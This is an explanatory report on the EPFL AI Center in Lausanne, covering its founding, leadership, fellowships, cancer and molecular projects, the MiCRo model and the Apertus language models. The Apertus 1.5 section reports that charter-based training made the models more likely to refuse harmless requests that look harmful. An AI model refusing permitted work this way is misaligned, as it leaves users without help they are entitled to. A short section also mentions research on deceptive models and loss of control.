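# The EPFL AI Center in Lausanne: founding, leadership, research programme and policy role

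## What is the EPFL AI Center, how did it begin and who runs it?

The EPFL AI Center coordinates artificial intelligence research, teaching and outside partnerships at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. It opened in November 2023 under two EPFL professors, Pascal Frossard and Marcel Salathé. Its website listed fourteen staff members in spring 2026. The research happens mainly in the laboratories of affiliated professors, and the Center counted more than 110 of them by November 2026.

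EPFL is based in Ecublens, beside Lausanne in the canton of Vaud. More than 12,000 students returned to its classes in autumn 2026, according to EPFL's *AI takes root in university curriculum* (2026). EPFL, ETH Zurich (the other federal institute of technology) and a few federal research institutes make up the ETH Domain, which the federal government funds and the ETH Board governs. The Board also appoints the professors of both schools, and it appointed nineteen at one meeting in May 2026, according to the ETH Board's *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2026).

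Much of the joint AI work between Lausanne and Zurich concerns foundation models. Developers train these large AI models once, at great cost, on broad data such as web text, and they or others then adapt them to many tasks. One example is Apertus, an open language model that EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. A year later, Anchisi (2026) reported in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that the Swiss company Proton would offer a newer version of Apertus in its chat assistant.

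### The opening

EPFL announced the new Center in the first half of November 2023. The announcement is undated, but it mentions the "recent" AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. A reprint with the same wording on the Swiss architecture and engineering site espazium, Rochat (2023), *Opening of the new EPFL AI Center*, is dated 14 November. The December date sometimes given for the Center is that of a news report on the launch, which the regional investment agency GGBA published on 5 December.

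EPFL described the Center as a hub that would draw on existing expertise across the institution. Salathé said it would coordinate new teaching, new strategic initiatives, and Applied Machine Learning Days (AMLD), EPFL's annual AI conference. The announcement contains no budget, research agenda or hiring plan.

The Center's link to AI safety is also weaker than some readers thought. Switzerland and other governments signed a declaration at Bletchley on identifying shared AI risks, studying them scientifically and developing policies against them. EPFL wrote that the Center's work "reflects" initiatives of this kind, and that the Center would focus on how "safe and effective AI" can advance innovation. GGBA's *EPFL’s new AI Center to pioneer AI research and collaboration in Switzerland* (2023) makes the connection much stronger. It describes the Center as "geared towards" finding and mitigating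 AI's problems, and it ends Salathé's remark about AMLD with a phrase on mitigating AI-related risks. In EPFL's text, the same remark is about collaboration with industry and the public sector. EPFL's version is the better evidence, and it describes a coordinating body with safety among its themes.

AMLD was the one item on Salathé's list that already existed. Salathé had co-founded it, and AMLD lists him among the speakers at the 2017 edition, along with the EPFL machine-learning professors Martin Jaggi and Volkan Cevher. By 2022 the speakers included senior researchers from Microsoft and Apple. The February 2025 edition included a panel on regulation with Cevher, a member of the Center's staff and Thomas Schneider of the Federal Office of Communications; a talk by Mark Greaves of the foundation Schmidt Sciences on philanthropic money for AI research; and a closing keynote on brain-inspired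 algorithms that replicate human behaviour (EPFL AI Center, 2025). The Center's website advertised the 2026 edition as the "AMLD Intelligence Summit" (EPFL AI Center, *Fabio Nobile*, events menu).

EPFL had tried to bring its AI researchers together before it founded the AI Center. GGBA's *EPFL launches Center for Intelligent Systems* (2020) reports that the institute opened a centre for machine learning, data science, computer vision and robotics in May 2020. The schools of engineering, computer science and basic sciences backed it. Its executive director, Jan Kerschgens, told EPFL that the goal was to get researchers out of their silos. Three years later, Frossard and Salathé promised something similar for the whole institution. The older centre no longer appears among the centres on EPFL's organisation chart of December 2025. The AI Center may have replaced it, but this is a guess, because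 the 2023 announcement does not mention the older centre.

### Mission and pillars

The Center's stated mission is "trustworthy, accessible, and inclusive AI". It defines trustworthy AI as reliable, interpretable, transparent and respectful of privacy. Alexander Ilic of the ETH AI Center, its counterpart in Zurich, also used "trustworthy", "accessible" and "inclusive" to describe that centre's vision in SwissCore's *Swiss research excellence for trustworthy AI*.

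*Pioneering AI, transforming futures* divides the EPFL AI Center's mission into three pillars: research, education and innovation. The research pillar aims to keep EPFL and Switzerland at the forefront of AI and its application to other sciences. The education pillar covers the coordination of AI teaching across EPFL and short courses that people outside a degree programme can take when they need them. Under innovation, the Center promises to connect with Swiss companies and public bodies and to build up "neutral" know-how. It does not define "neutral", which presumably means independent of any one vendor.

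In November 2026 the research menu on the Center's website listed research initiatives, the Swiss AI Initiative (the open-science programme that EPFL and ETH Zurich run together) and fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs. The education menu covered continuing education in AI and data; in August it had also listed a programme in AI product management and guidance for EPFL teachers on generative AI. The innovation menu was the most mixed, with an industry partnership programme, a start-up track, a Geneva initiative for humanitarian organisations and a citizens' assembly for public deliberation on AI.

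### What affiliation means

Professors who join the EPFL AI Center stay in their own laboratories. The Center's *Faculty members* lists each professor's laboratory, school and research areas, and includes people from all five of EPFL's schools and both of its colleges. Antoine Bosselut runs a natural language processing laboratory, and Auke Ijspeert runs a biorobotics laboratory. Anne-Florence Bitbol works in computational biology and Andreas Läuchli in theoretical physics. Some of the members study AI itself, while others use it as one tool among several. The Center links them, chiefly as a hub for projects that need more than one laboratory.

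The Center's news includes achievements that are not the Center's own. In November 2026, *Matthieu Wyart awarded ERC Synergy Grant* (Machado, 2026) reported on the Center's website that Wyart, an EPFL physicist, had won the grant for a project named DeCoR. The European Research Council awards Synergy Grants to teams of two to four principal investigators, so Wyart shares the credit with his team.

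The number of affiliates also needs to be read with care. The menu beside Anchisi's article of 17 September 2026 still read "Over 100 professors", and the menu beside Machado's article two months later read "Over 110". Both figures are rounded down, so the increase could be as small as one person. An earlier count suggests much faster growth. In October 2024, when the two schools announced their joint Swiss National AI Institute, the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* credited it with more than 70 AI-focused professors from the Lausanne and Zurich centres combined. Two years later Lausanne alone claimed over 110. Hiring can explain only a fraction of that increase, since the ETH Board made 52 new appointments across all disciplines at both schools in the year to May 2026. A broader definition of an AI professor is a more likely explanation.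 The figure counts only names on a list, and does not show how much time those professors give the Center, how many have received money from it, or how many have worked with a colleague they would not otherwise have met.

### Its place inside EPFL

EPFL's rules fit this picture of a linking body. The organisation ordinance (EPFL, 2019) puts centres and platforms in a separate category from schools and colleges. Under the regulation on centres (EPFL, 2022, version in force since January 2025), a centre is equivalent to a support service. A centre's first task is to bring together expertise on a subject that matters to EPFL's standing and that no single school covers.

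Under the same regulation, EPFL's Direction (the president and vice-presidents) creates each centre with a four-year mandate that can in principle be renewed twice. The vice presidency for academic affairs evaluates the centre before each mandate ends, and the centre closes if the Direction declines to renew it. If the AI Center's first mandate began when it opened, the first renewal decision is due around the end of 2027.

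EPFL's *Organisation Chart 2025* (2025) lists the Center as one of 26 centres and platforms under associate vice president David Atienza, who works within Ambrogio Fasoli's vice presidency for academic affairs. The group also includes the Space Center and the Center for Imaging. A separate vice presidency, for support to strategic initiatives, also has AI in its remit, according to EPFL's presentation of its current leadership. EPFL's *Organisation Chart 2026* (2026) lists Martin Rajman in that vice presidency as "Strategic Lead AI Initiatives". A few months earlier, EPFL's *Rajman, Martin* had listed him as director of specific projects at the AI Center. It is unclear whether Rajman changed jobs or holds both, and exactly how the two vice presidencies divide the work on AI.

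### The two founding professors

Pascal Frossard is a professor of electrical engineering who came to EPFL in 2003 from IBM's Watson research centre in New York State. He specialises in signal processing, the mathematics of extracting information from images, sound and other measurements. Part of his work is in graph signal processing, which extends those methods to data from networks, such as traffic readings at road junctions, where the pattern of connections matters as much as the values. He also works on computer vision and on interpretable machine learning, which aims to build models whose decisions people can understand. He continues this work alongside his role at the Center. EPFL's *Pascal Frossard*, a directory entry from October 2026, lists eighteen current doctoral students and a course on network machine learning. Frossard is also academic co-director of the Swiss Data Science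 Center, according to EPFL's *Frossard, Pascal*. The AI Center hosts the Lausanne unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers.

Marcel Salathé came to AI from biology. After a doctorate at ETH Zurich and posts at Stanford and Pennsylvania State University, he joined EPFL in 2015 and set up a digital epidemiology laboratory in Geneva. Epidemiologists traditionally learn about outbreaks from doctors, hospitals and surveys. Digital epidemiology adds data that people generate for other reasons, and in the Graduate Institute's *Geneva* (2015) Salathé named social media, wireless sensors and mobile phones as sources. Andrew Read, a former colleague, recalled in the SNSF's *Net, bugs and rock ’n’ roll* (2016) that Salathé was among the first to look for health information on Twitter, and that many people thought this was crazy. In 2016 Salathé founded the EPFL Extension School,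 which teaches digital skills online.

Salathé is best known for his work during Covid-19, when he belonged to the group behind DP-3T (Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing), a protocol for warning people who have been near an infected person without building a central register of who met whom. Each phone broadcasts random codes over Bluetooth, changes them often, and stores the codes it receives from phones nearby. A user who tests positive can release the keys that generated their codes. Every other phone then downloads those keys and checks them against the codes it has stored, so the list of encounters never leaves the device.

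Apple and Google built a similar system into their phones. USENIX's *Marcel Salathé, EPFL* says the DP-3T group's work influenced that system, while RegHorizon's *Marcel Salathé* says it "provided the foundation". Both are speaker profiles, which tend to be flattering, so the weaker claim is safer. DP-3T was a group effort and predates the Center by more than three years.

### Who holds the posts now

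EPFL's regulation provides for one academic director per centre, a professor whom the Direction appoints for four years, but the AI Center has had two, Marcel Salathé and Frossard. EPFL's *Salathé, Marcel* and the matching record for Frossard, both from October 2025, give each the title "Academic co-director". Frossard's directory entry of October 2026 and EPFL's *Marcel Salathé*, from May 2026, still place them in the Center's unit but without a title. The Center's website lists them under "Our founders", which leaves open whether they still lead it. Both probably do, since they remain attached to the unit and no other academic director has been publicly identified.

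An executive director runs the Center day to day. Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche held the post in 2024, but it is less clear who holds it now. She had come from Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where, according to AMLD, she handled partnerships with universities, including a joint research centre with EPFL and ETH Zurich. EPFL advertised the job on 19 January 2026. In the notice, *Executive Director* (2026), EPFL asks for a doctorate in an AI-related field, at least five years in the AI or technology industry and experience of raising money, and offers a fixed-term contract.

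The Center's website still named Schwiderski-Grosche as executive director in May 2026. She may still have been finishing her time in the post, or the page may have been out of date. The rest of the staff list does little to settle which. It included two AMLD event managers, two heads of communication, an industry liaison officer and a grant specialist, but no operations manager, although EPFL's *Operations Manager* (2025) had advertised that job in April 2025. EPFL advertised it again in June 2026, this time at 80 per cent and with more weight on accounts and audits. The new recruit was to start in October and support "the Directors", according to EPFL's *Operations Manager* (2026), whereas the 2025 notice specified the "Academic Directors". The change of wording might mean that a new executive director was in place by then, but it is very weak evidence. EPFL has named no successor in any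 public document found so far, so it is unclear who holds the post in December 2026.

The AI Center's financial plan and annual budgets also appear not to be public. Under the regulation, every centre starts with a financial plan that identifies the source of its funds. The operational director proposes a budget each year, and the associate vice president for centres and platforms decides on it. EPFL does expect part of the Center's money to come from elsewhere, since the job notices for the executive director and both operations managers all include work on a "broad and diverse fundraising strategy".

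## What research does the Center organise and fund?

The Center's budget is not public, so the best guides to its part in any project are calls for applications, partner lists and the funding notes in papers. These show three kinds of involvement. The Center pays for fellowships, partly with money from the Swiss AI Initiative. It hosts or helps to lead larger programmes that depend mostly on outside money, such as a national project on cancer care. It also publicises research that affiliated professors do in their own laboratories with grants from elsewhere.

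Outside grants probably fund most of the research. Matthieu Wyart's Synergy Grant alone will bring €4 million to EPFL over six years, according to Machado. Wyart and two colleagues in Barcelona and Trieste want to explain why AI models trained on different data end up with similar internal representations of the same meaning. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences awarded fellowships to EPFL professors Antoine Bosselut, Charlotte Bunne and Martin Schrimpf, according to the EPFL AI Center's *EPFL Professors named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (2025). Papageorgiou's *Two AI platforms transform molecular design* reports that Canadian and Swiss public funders paid for two tools for designing molecules.

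### Fellowships

The postdoctoral fellowships are the clearest example of research that the Center itself funds, although the Swiss AI Initiative contributes part of the money, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI in Research*. In its second call, which closed on 3 November 2025, the programme offered a salary for up to two years and CHF 5,000 a year for research costs and conference travel (EPFL, 2025). The Center's post about the call said that candidates from any country could apply if they had received their doctorate within the previous two years. Final-year doctoral students could also apply, provided they finished before the fellowship began.

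Each fellow must work with at least two laboratories headed by affiliated professors, which helps the Center connect groups that might not have worked together. Fellows are otherwise largely free to choose their research agenda. Applicants must also consider the possible effects of their research on society. A third call closed on 9 November 2026, according to EPFL.

The number of fellowships awarded in the first two calls is unclear. The EPFL AI Center's *Postdoctoral Fellows* names two people, Orr Paradise and Linus Bleistein. Its *Our Fellows & Researchers*, from October 2026, lists seven postdocs but mixes fellows with other researchers. Two of the seven have only one host professor, which does not fit the two-laboratory rule. If the other five are all fellows, the first two calls produced about five awards, but this is a guess.

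Paradise works on "self-proving models", which give an answer and then have to prove it correct to a separate program, the verifier, over several rounds of questions and replies. The verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability, whatever replies the model gives. Paradise and colleagues have trained models that do arithmetic and prove their results this way. The method needs a formal definition of a correct answer, so it suits computer code or circuit design much better than open-ended advice. Bleistein works on medical AI, where data are scarce and often incomplete. Part of the project is active learning, in which an algorithm selects the new examples it would learn most from.

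The doctoral fellowships are newer. For the 2026 call, the EPFL AI Center invited applications for EPFL doctoral candidates in their second to fourth year. An affiliated professor had to apply on the candidate's behalf, and the money goes towards the candidate's salary. The call has closed, but the number of awards is again unclear because the Center's October list has 29 doctoral students and does not show which hold a fellowship. Since the candidates already work in EPFL laboratories, the doctoral scheme mainly supports research that is under way, whereas the postdoctoral scheme can bring new people to Lausanne.

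### The ELLIS Unit Lausanne

The Center also hosts the ELLIS Unit Lausanne, which began in 2020 as one of the founding units of the ELLIS research network. Pascal Frossard directs the unit. In May 2026 it had 37 members: 20 fellows, 11 scholars and 6 ordinary members (ELLIS, 2026). Its members have mentored more than 30 doctoral students and postdocs and published more than 100 papers with researchers from other units. Both totals count from 2020, before the Center was founded, so the Center can take at most part of the credit.

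The unit works on health, the fundamentals of AI, and AI for science. In health, its members develop tools for diagnosis, treatment planning and drug discovery. On fundamentals, a 2024 paper reformulates a widely used training method to make models more robust with a similar amount of computation. In science, ELLIS highlights PET-MAD, a model that simulates how atoms interact in materials, and ChemCrow, which connects a language model to 18 chemistry tools so that it can plan and carry out syntheses.

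The unit mainly brings researchers together through summer schools and seminars and lets students have a second supervisor in another European unit. According to ELLIS, the unit and the Center scheduled a joint poster session for 2 December 2026, mainly for EPFL papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

### Cancer care and molecular design

The Lausanne and Zurich AI centres jointly lead the National AI Initiative for Precision Oncology (NAIPO). Precision oncology means choosing a cancer treatment based on the details of a patient's tumour, such as its mutations. The project's partners include university hospitals, private clinics and companies such as Roche. The EPFL AI Center's *Transforming cancer care with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the expected cost as CHF 18.9 million over four years. Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, provides about CHF 8.25 million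 of this, and the partners that will implement the system provide the rest.

According to Swissinfo's *Major new initiative aims to bring AI to cancer treatment in Switzerland*, language models will extract information from the medical records and treatment notes of consenting patients, while other AI tools analyse scans and tissue samples. The results will go to molecular tumour boards, where specialists discuss a patient's tumour and possible treatments. Olivier Michielin, one of NAIPO's clinical coordinators, already leads a group in Geneva that is building a similar tool, which predicts whether a therapy will work. The group trained it on about 100 patients and is checking it against about 500 past cases. Such small numbers are part of the reason hospitals want to learn from each other's data.

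Accounts differ on where those data will be kept. Swissinfo describes a "shared central repository", but the Center promises a federated system that does not centralise sensitive health data. In a federated system, each hospital keeps its own records, the analysis runs there, and only results such as model updates leave the hospital. Tune Insight, the company that supplies the data platform, also describes models that work across several institutions. The partners' account is more likely to be right because they are building the system. A federated system would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it, because a model can reveal details of the records it was trained on.

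The NAIPO infrastructure was still under development in May 2026, according to ELLIS. When the Center announced it in September 2025, the plan was to run pilots in hospitals and clinics and reach a first national rollout within four years, or by around 2029.

The Center's other named project is a collaboration with AITHYRA, the biomedical AI institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences. In October 2025 AITHYRA appointed Bruno Correia, an EPFL professor who designs proteins, as an adjunct principal investigator. According to the EPFL AI Center (2025), Correia coordinates two joint projects. One develops machine-learned descriptions of proteins to design new ones and predict which proteins will interact. The other uses generative AI to design small molecules, the type of compound found in most pills.

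Correia and AITHYRA's scientific director, Michael Bronstein, had worked together for years before the agreement. Their method, MaSIF (Molecular Surface Interaction Fingerprinting), turns patches of a protein's surface into numerical "fingerprints", which a program can compare to find surfaces that might fit together. OeAW, the Austrian academy, says this matters for drugs because a drug that binds to a protein changes the protein's surface, and a second protein may then stick to the new surface. Drugs that bring two proteins together in this way are called "molecular glues", and some work by destroying a protein that causes disease.

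The Center's announcement includes no budget, timetable or results. Correia and Bronstein had already collaborated for a long time, so it is hard to tell what the Center has added beyond a formal framework.

### What "trustworthy AI" covers

The Center's work on trustworthy AI covers four main problems: interpretability, robustness, privacy and evaluation. Wyart's project is about interpretability. Bleistein's work includes robustness, which means that a model keeps working when data are missing or differ from its training data. Privacy is central to NAIPO. Evaluation means testing what models can and cannot do. For example, Bosselut's laboratory helped create INCLUDE, which tests whether language models understand cultural context in many languages.

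Most of this research is about whether a hospital, company or public office could rely on an AI system in ordinary use. Paradise's self-proving models go further, because the verifier's guarantee holds even against a deceptive model.

### A brain-inspired language model

MiCRo (Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners) is an example of interpretability research in affiliated laboratories. It is a language model with specialised parts, designed so that users can see which part handled each word. Bosselut's language laboratory and Schrimpf's NeuroAI laboratory developed it with Greta Tuckute, a neuroscientist at Harvard and MIT. The Swiss trade magazine Netzwoche covered it in June 2026 in *EPFL entwickelt Sprachmodell nach dem Vorbild des Gehirns*.

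A language model passes text through a stack of layers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) divided each layer of existing small models into four "experts" for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Each expert is based on a known network in the human brain. At every layer, a component called the router picks an expert for each token.

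The EPFL AI Center's *EPFL researchers create an AI model that thinks like we do* gives the example of a woman who wants to split a CHF 60 dinner bill among three friends, one of whom has lost his job and is too proud to admit it. The model's router sends the numbers to the logic expert and the words about the friend's situation to the social expert. Users can also change the model's behaviour without changing the prompt, by switching an expert off or favouring it.

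The team trained the model in three stages:

- **Experts.** The team used 3,055 examples covering logic, social situations and world knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each phrase in the answers with the expert that should handle it, and each expert learned from its own phrases.
- **Router.** The team froze the rest of the model and trained the router on the same examples.
- **Whole model.** The team then trained all the parts together on about 939,000 general examples.

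The experts kept their separate roles through the final stage, even though its dataset was about 300 times larger than the first. In the finished models, the language expert handles most tokens in the early layers, and the other experts take over in deeper layers, depending on the subject.

To check that the experts matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks fell sharply without the logic expert and rose slightly without the social expert. On two broader benchmarks, some groups of tasks depended on one expert, while others drew on several. These tests are stronger evidence than the routing patterns alone because they show that the model relies on the logic expert for mathematics.

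The team also compared MiCRo with two models trained on the same amount of data, one with the same modular structure but no brain-inspired specialisation, and one with no modules. MiCRo matched or beat the modular comparison model on four reasoning benchmarks. The gains were significant for one version with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but a version with 3 billion gained on only some of the benchmarks.

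Another test, CogBench, measures how closely a model behaves like people in seven classic psychology experiments. The researchers rescaled each of its ten measures so that random behaviour scores 0 and human behaviour scores 1. For a score *s*, the error is |*s* − 1| / max(1, *s*), and the overall similarity is one minus the average error. A score of 0.8 gives an error of 0.2 and a score of 2 gives an error of 0.5, so overshooting human behaviour also lowers the similarity. MiCRo had a higher overall similarity than both comparison models, most clearly in the 1-billion-parameter version.

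These results fall well short of the model that "thinks like we do" in EPFL's headline. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not shown whether the method works above 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, or what happens with more experts. The evidence for the social expert is weaker than for the language and logic experts, because its brain-science test used far fewer examples. GPT-4o's labels shaped the experts from the start, so "social" partly means whatever GPT-4o labelled social. MiCRo makes answers easier to trace, but only to the level of the expert. A user can see that the logic expert handled a number, but not what the expert did with it.

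The paper's funders include the Swiss National Science Foundation, Innosuisse, Sony and Meta, but not the AI Center. But the Center lists the lead author, Badr AlKhamissi, among its fellows and researchers, so it may be supporting AlKhamissi's later work.

### Overlap with research on misaligned AI

Some AI safety researchers study how an advanced model might pursue goals that its developers did not intend, and how people could keep control of it. The Center's agenda overlaps only slightly with this work. The research areas that the Center and ELLIS describe do not include deception by models, loss of control or tests for dangerous capabilities. Of the 45 postdocs, doctoral students and visitors on the Center's October 2026 list, two have safety in their research label and another four have interpretability. Andi Nika's label is "Safe and Robust AI", but the description of the research is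 mostly about getting groups of language models to solve complex tasks together.

Robert West's Data Science Lab (DLAB) is the affiliated group that works most directly on the problem. West hosts three of the six people with those labels: Raghav Singhal, who works on safety and alignment, and Julian Minder and Andy Arditi, who work on interpretability. In February 2026 the lab advertised for a postdoc to lead research on safe AI and alignment and to contribute to Apertus, according to jobup.ch's *Postdoc position on AI alignment and safe AI available at EPFL DLAB* (2026). The aim is to keep a model aligned throughout its training. EPFL therefore has serious alignment research, but it looks more like the interest of one laboratory and a few individuals than a priority of the Center.

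### Teaching and industry programmes

The Center's own courses are mainly for working professionals and include an introduction to machine learning and generative AI. EPFL's new bachelor's degree in AI is a separate project of the School of Computer and Communication Sciences. It will admit its first students in 2027–2028 and include a compulsory course on AI ethics and policy, according to *EPFL introduces a new Bachelor in Artificial Intelligence* (Petersen, 2026). Companies can join the Center's own partnership programme, the joint Swiss National AI Institute, or both. The EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI Faster, Further, Together* lists the watchmaker Audemars Piguet as a member of both. It lists Google and the bank Julius Baer only as members of the joint institute, and the telecoms company Swisscom as the institute's strategic partner. Sony's agreement is with EPFL as a whole.

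## How do the Lausanne and Zurich centres work together?

The EPFL AI Center and the ETH AI Center work together mainly through the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme that builds large AI models and publishes them openly. ETH Zurich and EPFL launched it on 4 December 2023, a few weeks after the Lausanne centre opened. In October 2024 they founded the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI) to run it.

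Each centre belongs to its own school, and together they lead a joint institute, SNAI. SNAI's first programme is the Swiss AI Initiative, which the EPFL AI Center sometimes calls the "Swiss National AI Initiative". The programme's main product is the language model Apertus. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, which is part of ETH Zurich, provides the computer for the programme. Both centres also run local programmes outside SNAI.

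### Computing time and money

At the launch, the schools promised transparent language models and specialised models for fields such as medicine, robotics and climate science. More than 75 professors had already joined, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative aims for global leadership in AI*.

To start the Initiative, the schools set aside ten million GPU hours over twelve months on Alps, the new supercomputer at CSCS, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024). Alps has over 10,000 GPUs, so this was about 11 per cent of the GPU hours it could deliver in a year.

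When the schools founded SNAI, the ETH Board allocated CHF 20 million to the Swiss AI Initiative for 2025–2028, an average of CHF 5 million a year. ETH Zurich, EPFL and outside funders also contribute, but the announcement does not give amounts. There was probably only one CHF 20 million grant, since the ETH Board and the Swiss AI Initiative each describe a single grant. The EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* mentions the sum twice and could be read as describing two.

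The computing time may be worth more than the four-year grant. At an illustrative price of CHF 2 per GPU hour, the first ten million hours would be worth CHF 20 million, as much as the grant itself.

SNAI also has partners outside the two schools. Swisscom, its strategic partner, now offers Apertus on its cloud. Google's philanthropic arm has funded Swiss AI research, and Google's SNAI membership supports work on languages, climate and the evaluation of generative models. SNAI's agreement with Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI covers large models and their effects on society.

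### Who makes the decisions

A steering committee sets the Swiss AI Initiative's strategy and allocates its resources. According to the Initiative's *Organization*, the two schools have equal voting power. Ana Klimovic, Andreas Krause and Siddhartha Mishra vote for the ETH AI Center, and Pascal Frossard, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut vote for the EPFL AI Center. Joost VandeVondele of CSCS is an observer. It is unclear what happens in a tie.

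All the voting members except Klimovic are also academic leads on at least one project with a computing grant from the Swiss AI Initiative, according to its *All Projects* list. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small country with few specialists, but it makes rules on conflicts of interest important. The Initiative's description of the committee does not mention any.

SNAI's first executive co-directors were Alexander Ilic and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche, then the executive directors of the Zurich and Lausanne centres. In July 2026 SNAI listed Ilic and Martin Rajman as its executive committee and labelled both "ETH AI Center", which would mean Zurich held both posts if the labels were correct.

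The label is almost certainly wrong for Rajman. EPFL's 2026 organisation chart places Rajman in one of its vice presidencies, and the Apertus technical reports of September 2025 and October 2026 both list Rajman under EPFL. The website also labels both people "Steering Committee" under the heading "Executive Committee", so someone may have copied a template without correcting it. Each school therefore seems to have one executive post, as the founding agreement intended. Rajman may also have replaced Schwiderski-Grosche as co-director of SNAI, but neither school appears to have announced this.

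Of the 17 listed projects, 11 have academic leads from both ETH Zurich and EPFL, including projects on chemistry, weather and climate, and university teaching. Neither of the two projects with an explicit focus on AI safety has leads from both schools. ETH Zurich professors lead one on testing language models for safety and legal compliance, and EPFL's Robert West leads one on safer training with researchers from other universities.

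### How researchers get computing time

Researchers can apply for large or small grants of time on Alps. Large grants last one year and are for projects that need more than 500,000 GPU hours. The Initiative holds two calls a year for these, and the fourth closed on 14 September 2026. Small grants last six months, and researchers can apply for them at any time.

A team applying for a large grant needs at least one key member from the ETH Domain. For a small grant, a member from any Swiss academic institution is enough. Researchers from other countries can take part. Every team must aim to produce something open, such as a model, a dataset or software.

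A grant of 500,000 GPU hours would last about five days on 4,096 GPUs, the most the Apertus team used for its first models, or a year on 57 GPUs. This is enough to train a specialised model or run many experiments, but far too little to build the larger Apertus model from scratch. In *Unlocking new insights in Digital Heritage* (2026), Lavrovsky, the community lead for Apertus, says that training took about three months on up to four thousand GPUs. That is at most about nine million GPU hours.

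The Initiative planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU hours in 2026, enough for 20 to 40 large grants of the minimum size. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus uses a significant share of the available public computing resources. Lavrovsky acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about how to allocate those resources.

### How the team built Apertus

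Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL lead the Apertus project with Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich. The core team for the latest version has 13 people from EPFL and 10 from ETH Zurich. The EPFL AI Center helps govern the programme and publicises the results, but the technical work happens in the professors' groups and at CSCS. The Center can therefore claim only part of the credit for Apertus, which is a joint product of the two schools and CSCS.

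*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it in languages other than English. The later stage of training, which teaches a model to respond to users, covered 149 languages, so Apertus cannot necessarily hold a conversation in all 1,811.

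The Apertus team published the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model along with the finished model. Other researchers can therefore check what went into it and, with enough computing power, repeat the training. Many "open" models are only open-weight, which means that anyone can download the finished model but not the data behind it.

The team also tried to respect website owners who use a robots.txt file, which lists what automated crawlers should avoid, to keep AI developers from using their pages. It applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web as well. If an owner had blocked AI crawlers in 2024, for example, the team also excluded copies of the site from 2020. This removed about 8 per cent of the English data and 4 per cent of the rest, according to Lavrovsky.

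The team used Goldfish loss to limit memorisation. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a text from the tokens before it. Goldfish loss skips a random selection of tokens, so the model is not trained to predict them. If the model later starts to reproduce the text, it has to guess the skipped tokens and is likely to diverge from the original.

The researchers could not get the model to reproduce test passages it had seen 128 times, even when they prompted it with the preceding 5,000 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model without this protection memorised a significant amount. But the method targets only word-for-word copying, so it would not stop a model from paraphrasing a protected text.

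In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the public summary of the newer version's training data a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The summary scored full marks on public datasets but almost nothing on crawled data, because the team said it had used crawlers but did not explain how. The grades apply to the summary and not to the data, which the team has made available for download.

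### What changed in Apertus 1.5

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Jaggi says it builds on the first release and is not an entirely new model (CSCS, 2026). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team trained the smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger one on another 2 trillion. The larger model received half the planned amount because the team wanted to free up resources for the next Apertus project.

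The main changes are:

- **Images and audio.** The model can now take in images and speech, although it still answers only in text. Software first turns them into tokens. An image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, and a minute of audio becomes 2,400.
- **Longer documents.** The model can handle 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before.
- **Thinking mode.** Users can let the model reason before it answers. This raised the smaller model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 51 to 71 per cent.

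The team kept Goldfish loss and the opt-out rules, but the rules are harder to apply to images. Some image datasets record where a file is stored but not the page it appeared on, so the team could not check whether the page's owner had opted out.

Apertus 1.5 also adheres more closely to the Apertus Charter, a public document on how the model should behave. The team used other AI models to rate possible answers against the charter, then trained Apertus to prefer the higher-rated ones. This raised the larger model's score for agreement with the charter from 51 to 72 per cent. But both models became more likely to refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

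None of this used direct feedback from people, which the September 2026 partnership with Proton should provide. Proton's Lumo assistant, which now offers Apertus 1.5, has tens of millions of users, according to Anchisi. Chats stay private, but users can choose to send the research team anonymised feedback on the answers, which should help the team find common mistakes. The main weakness of this feedback is that it will come from volunteers who already use a privacy-focused product, and they may not want the same things as a court or a hospital.

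### How good is it?

The table shows scores from Xu and colleagues for the larger Apertus models and three others, all with thinking mode off. OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, is fully open like Apertus, while Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are open-weight. The figure before "B" is the number of parameters in billions, and all scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
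|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 78.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
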